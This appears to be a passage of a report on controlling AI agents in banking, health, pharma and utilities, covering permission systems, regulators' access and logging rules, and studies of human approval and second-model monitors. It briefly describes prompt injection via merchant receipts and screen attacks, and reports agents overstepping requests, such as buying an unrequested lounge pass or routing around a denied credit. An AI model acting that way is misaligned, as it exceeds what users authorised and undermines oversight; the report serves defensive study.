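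PAuth avoids the problem by asking the user. Progent compares old and new rules, which can catch an expansion but can't show whether the first set of rules was too broad. In both systems a language model interprets the request, so its mistakes can become part of the rules. PAuth's developers expect most of these mistakes to block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule would do harm only if it matched the exact amount and recipient in an attacker's call.

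Agents that operate a screen are harder to control because a click at the same place can open a message in one window and delete it in another. Rules about clicks therefore do little to limit what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests a browser sends to a website, since these show what a click will do. This requires help from the website's developers.

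*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the two-model design to agents that use a screen. Its strongest defenses raised the total overhead to 6.57 times but still could not reliably stop fake cookie banners or attacks that altered the pixels on the screen. This matters for hospitals and utilities because the screen may be an agent's only way to use some of their older software.

None of these designs prevents harmful use of a permitted action. For example, a dishonest merchant could write a receipt that persuades the dispute agent to reject a valid dispute without triggering any rule. In such cases, the bank depends on the model's judgment or on a person's approval.

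There is also no agreed way to measure the trouble enforcement causes. Shi and colleagues count the share of rule changes that need approval, Sharma and colleagues count the tasks that lead to a question, and Iyer and Babu count the tasks that fail because the software hid a necessary tool. Progent's 6% and PAuth's 29% therefore can't be compared. For example, if 6% of rule changes need approval and each task involves ten changes, nearly half of tasks would interrupt someone, assuming the approvals fall at random.

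In the aiAuthZ tests, a strict list of approved payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% on both models, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list also blocked seven calls that served an attacker, although no attack had succeeded without it. Whether the list is worth using depends on how often a bank's customers pay someone new, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

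## What do regulators require of access, review and records?

Regulators of banks, hospitals, drug makers and electric utilities already require companies to limit access to sensitive systems and to record who uses them. Most of these rules predate AI agents, but they apply to the systems that agents connect to, so a company can't avoid them by handing the work to software. But very few binding rules now in force require a person to check what an AI tool does, and most of what regulators have published on human review is guidance.

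A company that breaks a binding rule can face a fine or an order to change its practices. Guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice. Where a regulator has published neither rules nor guidance, broader duties still apply, such as a US bank's duty to operate safely.

Under a rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, examiners can't criticize a bank for failing to comply with guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of safe conduct (federal regulation as republished by CustomsMobile). A bank that ignores guidance hasn't broken a rule, but it may have to explain why its own approach is safe.

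### US banks

US banks use model risk management to check their statistical models, such as those that produce credit scores. A bank tests a model before relying on it, has someone other than the model's developers challenge it, and monitors it afterwards. Federal regulators described this process in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7.

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version (OCC Bulletin 2026-13, or SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that reads the score and writes to the customer.

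This gap matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, which could lead to something more specific.

The law still applies to agents that the guidance leaves out. Federal information security standards require banks to consider controls such as separating duties and restricting customer information to authorized people, and to adopt the controls that suit them. New York's cybersecurity regulation is more specific, requiring the banks and insurers that the state licenses to limit users' access to what their jobs require and to review that access at least once a year. They must also keep, for at least five years, records that would let them reconstruct material financial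 transactions.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate agents and generative AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order, and it covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including assistants that summarize emails. The title is misleading to readers who know the term as a name for machines that outperform people at everything.

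The OCC groups 16 components into six pillars. The last column below illustrates each one with a question an examiner might ask about the invented bank's dispute agent:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may carry out | Can it issue credits, and how large? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | What if it credits the wrong customer? |
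| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Does software outside the model check each credit? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Who gets an alert before the daily cap? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Can employees handle 333 disputes a day without it? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone last test the $200 limit? |

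The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency the tool has been given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

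Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists permission scope as a risk factor, along with reversibility, data sensitivity and the tool's connections to other systems. It adds that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Under the OCC's factors, a dispute agent with a broad service account belongs in a higher tier than one with narrow permissions, even if both run on the same model. Narrow permissions could therefore reduce the testing and review a bank needs, as well as the harm from an error.

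The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the tool and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee with a stop button lacks that ability if the agent works too fast to follow. The right level of involvement depends partly on volume and on whether the bank can reverse the action.

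Before launching an agent and after a material change to it, a bank may also document the agent's purpose, who may use it, what it can access and when a person should step in. This record is similar to the permission table a security team would write anyway.

The OCC says its framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations, and banks aren't expected to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is cautious, and it describes many things a bank "may" do. Banks would still be wise to read it, because their examiners have it. The OCC also expects all activities, including those that use new technology, to be safe, sound and lawful, so an examiner could object to an agent with unlimited credits without treating the framework as a rule.

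State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That percentage counts banks rather than assets, and many of the largest banks have national charters, so the OCC supervises them.

### Financial companies in Britain and the EU

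The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies' conduct in Britain, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026. It is guidance, but unlike the OCC's framework, it sets out what the FCA expects of companies and ties those expectations to binding duties.

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a company and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI tool, whether the company built it or bought it. The company should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the tool has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The FCA also points to the Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules that require companies to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm.

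A bank could break the Consumer Duty if its AI agent wrongly rejected thousands of disputes, even though no British rule limits how many disputes an agent may handle alone. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's position is that existing rules apply to AI and no new ones will be added.

The guidance also covers customers' own agents, which US banks have been blocking. The FCA asks companies to work out how they will recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, and what liability would follow. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent that arranges borrowing, payments or investments may require FCA authorization, even if the company behind it calls itself a technology provider.

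The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to limit access to what approved functions and activities need. More detailed rules under the act explicitly refer to least privilege, need-to-know and separation of duties. Companies must review access rights every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and every year for other systems.

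These detailed rules also restrict generic and shared accounts, because a company must always be able to identify who did what in its systems. Delegated access fits this rule well, but a service account that several departments share through one assistant would be hard to defend. DORA doesn't say whether a person must approve an agent's actions.

### Hospitals and the minimum necessary standard

US hospitals must follow the Privacy Rule and the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. The Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed for a particular purpose. For instance, a billing clerk checking an X-ray charge shouldn't receive the patient's psychiatric history.

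The standard doesn't apply when a health care provider requests or receives information for treatment. If a cardiologist asks another hospital for a patient's record in order to treat the patient, neither the cardiologist nor the hospital has to work out the minimum information needed. Regulators made this exception so that doctors wouldn't withhold information that turned out to matter.

HIPAA's exception for treatment covers disclosures, which send information outside the organization, but not uses, which happen inside it. For internal uses, a hospital must identify which groups of staff need access, which categories of information they need and under what conditions, and then make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. The hospital can decide that doctors and nurses need whole charts, but it has to justify that in its policy.

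Suppose a hospital with 500,000 charts buys an assistant that can search all of them. A nurse with 24 patients asks it whether one of them has ever reacted badly to penicillin. The nurse may well be entitled to search that patient's whole chart, since an allergy could appear anywhere in it, but the question gives no reason to search the other 499,999.

The hospital could put every chart in a single search index and still limit which charts each search can reach. Before the search runs, software would look up which patients the nurse is treating and exclude all other charts. The model would then receive only text that the nurse may see. Telling the model to ignore other patients is a weaker safeguard, because the model would already have their information and could repeat it by mistake.

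Some treatment questions require a wider search, such as how earlier patients with a rare condition responded to a drug. For these, the hospital could have the tool return counts, or short extracts without names, instead of full charts. HIPAA doesn't require this design, but using it is an easy way to show a reasonable effort.

An outside vendor that runs the assistant usually becomes a "business associate", which needs a contract with the hospital and must itself follow the minimum necessary standard. The vendor isn't treating the patient, so the treatment exception may not allow the hospital to send it every chart.

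The Security Rule's technical requirements already come close to covering AI agents. Hospitals must limit access to electronic health information to people "or software programs" that they have granted access rights. They must also give each user a unique identifier and have a way to record and examine activity in their systems. The rule doesn't require a person to review an AI tool's output.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. It would require multifactor authentication, encryption, network segmentation and an inventory of technology, which the department said should include AI software that handles patients' electronic data. Organizations would have 240 days to comply after a final rule is published. The department's target for the final rule was May 2026, so even if it met that target, compliance would not be required until late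 December 2026 at the earliest. Hospitals must still follow the existing rule.

### Drug makers

21 CFR Part 11, a US regulation from 1997, governs the electronic records and signatures that drug makers keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Companies must limit system access to authorized individuals and check that each person has the authority to perform an operation, such as changing or signing a record. The system must also keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of entries that create, change or delete records, and new entries must not hide old ones.

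Part 11 is stricter about signatures than about access. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may use it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An agent could prepare the record of a finished batch of tablets, but its account should not have permission to sign it. If the agent signs with a pharmacist's password, the signature is false even if every figure in the record is correct.

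In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11's binding requirements, namely those on validation, audit trails, and the retention and copying of records. It didn't extend that discretion to access limits or authority checks, and drug makers still have to meet the underlying rules on manufacturing records.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) that deals specifically with AI. The draft, known as Annex 22, would allow only static, deterministic models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't keep learning during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications.

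Companies could use generative models for less critical work if qualified staff are always responsible for checking that the output is suitable. For example, they could use a language model to draft a training schedule, but not to decide whether to reject a contaminated batch.

The draft also says that if a company tests a model less because a person will make the final decision, it should keep records of that person's review. For a critical process, the person may have to check every output. Few regulatory texts treat testing and human review as partial substitutes. The consultation closed in October 2025, and adoption of a final text is unconfirmed. Drug makers would take a risk by building a critical process around a language model before they know whether the final text will keep the ban.

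### Electric utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for companies that run the high-voltage power grid. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computer security, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

For the more important control systems, a utility must authorize electronic access according to need. Every quarter it must check that people with active access have authorization on record, and at least every 15 months it must confirm that each account's privileges are correct and necessary. When someone leaves, the utility has 24 hours to remove their ability to log in remotely. It must also record successful and failed logins where its systems can do so, and at the more important sites it must keep these logs for at least 90 days.

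NERC wrote many of these rules for people, who need security training and a criminal history check before they get access. An AI agent can't meet either requirement, so a utility has to treat it as software that belongs to an authorized employee or as part of the control system itself. This choice affects which remote access rules apply. NERC defines "interactive remote access" as access that a person initiates, and utilities must route it through an intermediate system and require multifactor authentication. An agent that connects on its own schedule may instead count as system-to-system communication, to which fewer of these requirements apply.

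Utilities must still be able to see and cut off vendors' remote connections, including those between systems, which would cover, for example, an agent that a turbine manufacturer operates remotely. The standards have no rule on whether an agent may open a breaker without an operator's approval. Until NERC addresses this, a cautious utility would apply the stricter rules for people to any agent that can operate equipment and give most agents read-only copies of the data.

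### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the broadest binding requirements for human oversight and logs, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that scores people's creditworthiness, sets prices for life or health insurance, triages emergency patients or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. The credit category excludes fraud detection. The dispute agent probably isn't high-risk, although it moves money and reads sensitive data.

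The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. A company that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require approval of each action, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. These rules largely rest on the assumption that such oversight catches errors.

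High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Both the developer and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial companies can keep these logs with the records they already maintain under financial law.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A bank that scores loans with AI has 16 more months to prepare, but DORA's access rules already apply to the same system.

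### Where the rules conflict or run out

Investigators want full logs, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a given purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months and lets data protection law override that minimum, but companies have to work out when it does.

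The dispute agent can read about 3,300 open cases at a time. If the bank logs the full text of everything the agent reads, the log will contain material from about 60,000 disputes after six months and 600,000 after five years. An attacker could therefore get far more data from the log than from the agent.

A sensible compromise is to keep two records. The long-term log would contain the time, the agent, the employee, the record number, the requested action, the rule that applied and the result, but not the customer's letter or transactions. A more restricted store would hold the full text for perhaps 30 days, or longer if there is an investigation. The bank could also keep a digital fingerprint of each document to prove later which version the agent read.

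If the bank discovers after 90 days that a merchant's receipts contained prompt injections, it will know which credits the agent issued but may no longer have the text that caused them. The 30-day retention period should therefore depend on how long the bank usually takes to discover a problem, and a bank with little experience of agents may need a longer one.

Periodic access reviews also work poorly for agents. DORA's six-month review makes sense for an employee whose permissions last for years. With delegated access, an agent might receive thousands of tokens a day that each expire in five minutes, and it might hold none on the day of the review. Reviewers could therefore miss that the authorization server issues tokens that are far too broad. They should review the rules for issuing tokens and a sample of the tokens that agents received.

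A company that operates in several countries may also need to give the same tool different permissions in each. A drug maker could let a language model help classify manufacturing defects in an American plant, provided it met the FDA's rules on validation and records. The Annex 22 draft could prohibit the same use in Ireland, however well the model performed. Following the stricter rule everywhere is simplest, but the American plant would lose any benefit from the tool.

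The widest gap in the rules concerns responsibility when several agents work together. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, warned that a flaw in one agent can spread errors to others and make the source hard to find. Access rules help a little, since using a narrow token at each handover leaves a record, but none of the rules described here covers how companies should divide the loss.

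### Flexibility or firmer rules?

Banks have a reasonable case against detailed AI rules. The technology changes faster than rulemaking, and the same model can be nearly harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A rule requiring a person to approve every agent action would treat a calendar lookup like a wire transfer. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article also says that forcing language models into a framework designed for statistical models was slowing careful projects. In Britain, TheCityUK expects agents to carry out payments for customers and favors keeping AI within existing regulated frameworks, according to its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*.

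The same American Banker article also makes the critics' main point, that removing an unsuitable framework leaves a gap if nothing replaces it. Examiners will still ask questions, so banks may face unwritten expectations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the old SR 11-7 had in effect been a rule despite its label. The OCC's November framework partly addresses the critics' concern by showing banks what examiners may ask, but it gives them no standard they can be sure of meeting.

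Regulators seem unsure whether their current guidance is adequate. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing frameworks and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future" (Quartz, 2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

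Many companies in Britain want clearer guidance, but not necessarily new law. UK Finance called the expectations for a human in the loop unclear when agents are involved. Companies told officials that guidance was scattered across too many sources, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October to give examples of good and poor practice, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that it shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Senior managers can be personally accountable for a tool even if nobody has specified the controls it must have.

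British regulators want tougher rules as AI agents spread in banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, but the changes under discussion look modest. After the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers will stay as they are, and the FCA will examine which activities need authorization, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

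The case for new law looks weaker for access than for human review. DORA, HIPAA and New York's regulation already require narrow access without mentioning any particular technology, and regulators mostly need to explain how those duties apply to an agent. But if a US bank lets an agent issue credits unsupervised, no rule specifies what error rate is acceptable or who should check. A single error rate for every use would be a mistake, but regulators could require companies to write down, before removing a human approval step, what evidence they relied on and what would make them restore it. Banks would keep their flexibility, and examiners would have a specific record to inspect.

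### The rules by sector

| Sector | Access rule | Human review | Records | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Controls that admit only authorized people to customer information | No general AI rule; the OCC describes options | Vary by activity | Security standards binding; April guidance omits agents; OCC framework sets no expectations |
| New York-licensed banks and insurers | Only what the job requires; yearly review | No general AI rule in the cybersecurity regulation | Five years for reconstructing material transactions | Binding |
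| UK finance | Controls suited to the tool's autonomy and risks | No fixed rule; senior managers accountable | General record-keeping duties | Consumer Duty binding; agent guidance issued November 24 |
| EU finance | Least privilege; review every six or 12 months | Not specified in DORA | Users identifiable for their actions | Binding since January 2025 |
| US health care | Minimum necessary, except treatment disclosures and requests | Not specified in HIPAA | Means of recording and examining system activity | Binding; stricter 2025 proposal not yet in effect |
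| US medicines | Authorized individuals; authority checks | Signatures belong to one person | Time-stamped audit trail | Part 11 binding, with some enforcement discretion |
| EU medicines | Draft bars generative AI from critical GMP work | Qualified staff responsible for generative output in other GMP work | Review records if testing is reduced | Annex 22 draft of July 2025; final adoption unconfirmed |
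| North American power grid | Access according to need; periodic checks | Not specified for AI | Login records, 90 days at more important sites | Binding; written mainly for people |
| EU high-risk AI | Depends on sector law | Trained people able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs, at least six months | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

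## Does human approval of each action keep a tool safe?

Human approval makes an AI tool safer when the reviewer can recognize a bad action and has time to look for one. In experiments, however, professionals often accept wrong advice from AI, and users of coding agents approve almost every request.

### What approval adds

If the invented bank's dispute agent drafts a letter that gives the wrong reason for rejecting a dispute, the employee who checks the letter can correct it before the customer reads it. Limiting the agent's permissions can't prevent this error, because writing letters is part of its job.

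Checking drafts can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice transcription in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

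Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the action, and that person's name goes in the log. Holding them responsible for an error is fair only if they had a realistic chance of finding it.

Finally, the bank can use employees' decisions to estimate the agent's error rate. If employees correct 30 letters in 3,000, the first estimate is 1%. But if they approve letters without reading them, the estimate will be close to zero even when the agent makes many errors.

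### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three faulty cases,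 scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of that gap may be due to physicians not getting helpful advice rather than to harm from the bad advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against a tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An agent that performs well for months may build the same trust in its reviewers before it makes a serious mistake.

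AI advice can still help on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Some agreement with wrong advice also happens because the case is hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated consultations with 13 physicians. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and one author works for the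 company that makes the assistant.

The most reassuring result comes from a randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists were misled into adopting a wrong AI output in only 0.2% of observations. But that percentage includes observations in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they adopted. The share would be a tenth if the AI was wrong in 2% of observations, and half if it was wrong in 0.4%. The trials with planted errors measure how often people accept bad advice, and a company has to combine that rate with how often its own tool gives bad advice.

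Bank employees seem to have similar difficulties. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that, in interviews and workshops, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

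### How often people approve agents' requests

The physicians in these studies judged a handful of cases, but a person supervising an agent may face hundreds of requests. Supervisors in that position often stop paying close attention to the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were sensible.

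Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks for fewer approvals.

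Experienced users are less likely to approve each action, but they still supervise. In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Users may have learned when to step in, or they may have been giving the agent harder work.

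*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about approving AI agents' actions. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain secrets. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The reason isn't clear from the survey, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about risks will make them more careful. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

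*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver, so it may have little to do with trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do.

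Asking people to approve fewer actions may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group reviewed only the ten actions a model had flagged for a decision, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9% of them.

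Yan also let a third group write standing rules in advance. Its members chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some participants may have liked what the agent offered, since most people in every group let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants also had no real money at stake.

### The arithmetic of attention

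If the bank's employees spend three minutes on each of the 333 disputes that arrive in a day, review takes nearly 17 hours of work. At 20 seconds each, it takes under two hours, but 20 seconds is barely enough to read the letter, let alone compare it with the customer's transactions.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of disputes wrong, or about 100 a month. Employees who spend three minutes on each case catch 80 of these errors, and employees who spend 20 seconds catch 15. The careful review takes 500 hours a month and the quick one about 56, so the bank spends 444 extra hours to catch 65 more errors, or nearly seven hours per additional error.

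Seven hours is far too long to spend preventing a mistaken $84 credit, but it may be reasonable for stopping a letter that would wrongly tell a customer to repay $5,000. The bank therefore shouldn't give every case the same attention. In the time it takes to glance at all 333 cases, a reviewer could review 37 properly.

### What makes approval meaningful

Software can often remove the need to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. Some products ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. People do seem to read plans, though part of the difference is that a plan gives them more to disagree with.

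The bank could apply the same idea to its letters. About 133 of the 333 disputes end in a credit, and ordinary code could write those letters from the bank's records. Employees would then read only the other 200, which would take ten hours a day instead of 17. Those are also the cases where a wrong decision costs the customer money. Actions that the bank can't reverse or that involve large sums should still require approval, even if they are rare.

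Each approval request should show what the action will do and whether anyone can undo it. A developer who sees only the command `python3 setup.py` can't tell what the script contains. To review a disputed charge, an employee needs to see the charge, the customer's explanation and the rule the agent applied. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review.

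Evidence can also mislead reviewers. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer. They did so in only eight of 23 cases if they thought a source did support it. The numbers are small, and misleading sources may be more common on hard questions. Still, the agent shouldn't choose all the evidence its reviewer sees. The bank's software can fetch the charge and the receipt directly and show facts that count against the agent's decision, such as an earlier refund from the same merchant.

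Reviewers need enough time, knowledge of the work and authority to refuse an action, which the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will also require. A bank that ranks reviewers by how many cases they clear per hour encourages them to approve actions without checking them. Reviewers also need written grounds for overriding the agent, so that a refusal doesn't look like obstruction.

An employee's refusal should also apply to the whole case until a person reopens it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If an employee refuses a $300 credit, the agent shouldn't be able to propose two credits of $150 instead.

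### Planted errors

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding cases with known errors to their queue. Anthropic's experiment used this method, and companies can use it routinely.

Suppose the bank plants 100 faulty letters over three months and employees catch 60. The detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the bank planted only ten letters and employees caught six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

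The bank can also use the detection rate to correct its estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If employees catch 60% of errors and found 30 in 3,000 real letters, the letters probably contained about 50 errors, of which about 20 reached customers.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors are about as hard to find as real ones. A letter addressed to the wrong person is easy to catch, and a bank that plants only such letters will overestimate its reviewers. The agent's past mistakes are good errors to plant, and so are omissions. The software must also stop a planted letter from going out if an employee approves it. The bank should tell employees about the practice and use the results to fix the process rather than to punish them, because employees who expect punishment may start refusing good letters to be safe.

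### Monitoring, sampling and a second model

Approval in advance is only one way to review an agent. The table compares it with the alternatives for the bank's 10,000 disputes a month, at three minutes for each case that an employee reviews:

| Method | Employee time a month | Can it stop an error before it takes effect? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 500 hours | Yes | Attention falls as requests accumulate |
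| Watch the agent live | 720 hours, around the clock | Only if the employee reacts in time | Long periods with nothing to do |
| Check 5% of cases afterwards | 25 hours | No | Misses rare errors |
| Second model checks all and passes 2% to an employee | About 10 hours | Yes | May share the first model's mistakes |

Live monitoring suits slow or reversible work, and one person can watch several agents if software alerts them to unusual activity. Sampling suits errors that are common and easy to correct. A sample of 500 cases would contain about five examples of an error that affects 1% of disputes, but it would have a 95% chance of containing no examples of an error that affects one dispute in 10,000. The employee can take longer over each sampled case because nobody is waiting for the result.

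Review by a second model is the newest of these methods. Claude Code's "auto mode" sends riskier actions to a separate model, which decides whether the user authorized them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and a prompt injection in a document can't reach the reviewer directly. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully.

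In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Auto mode did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, the dispute agent's 60,000 requests a month would produce about 240 mistaken refusals.

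A second model is therefore probably better than a tired person clicking through requests, at least for coding. It compares much less favorably with a careful expert, and Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Other models can also help the person who decides. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians, who received wrong advice from ChatGPT in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice. The bank could use a similar signal to send doubtful letters to its most experienced employees.

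### When nobody owns the result

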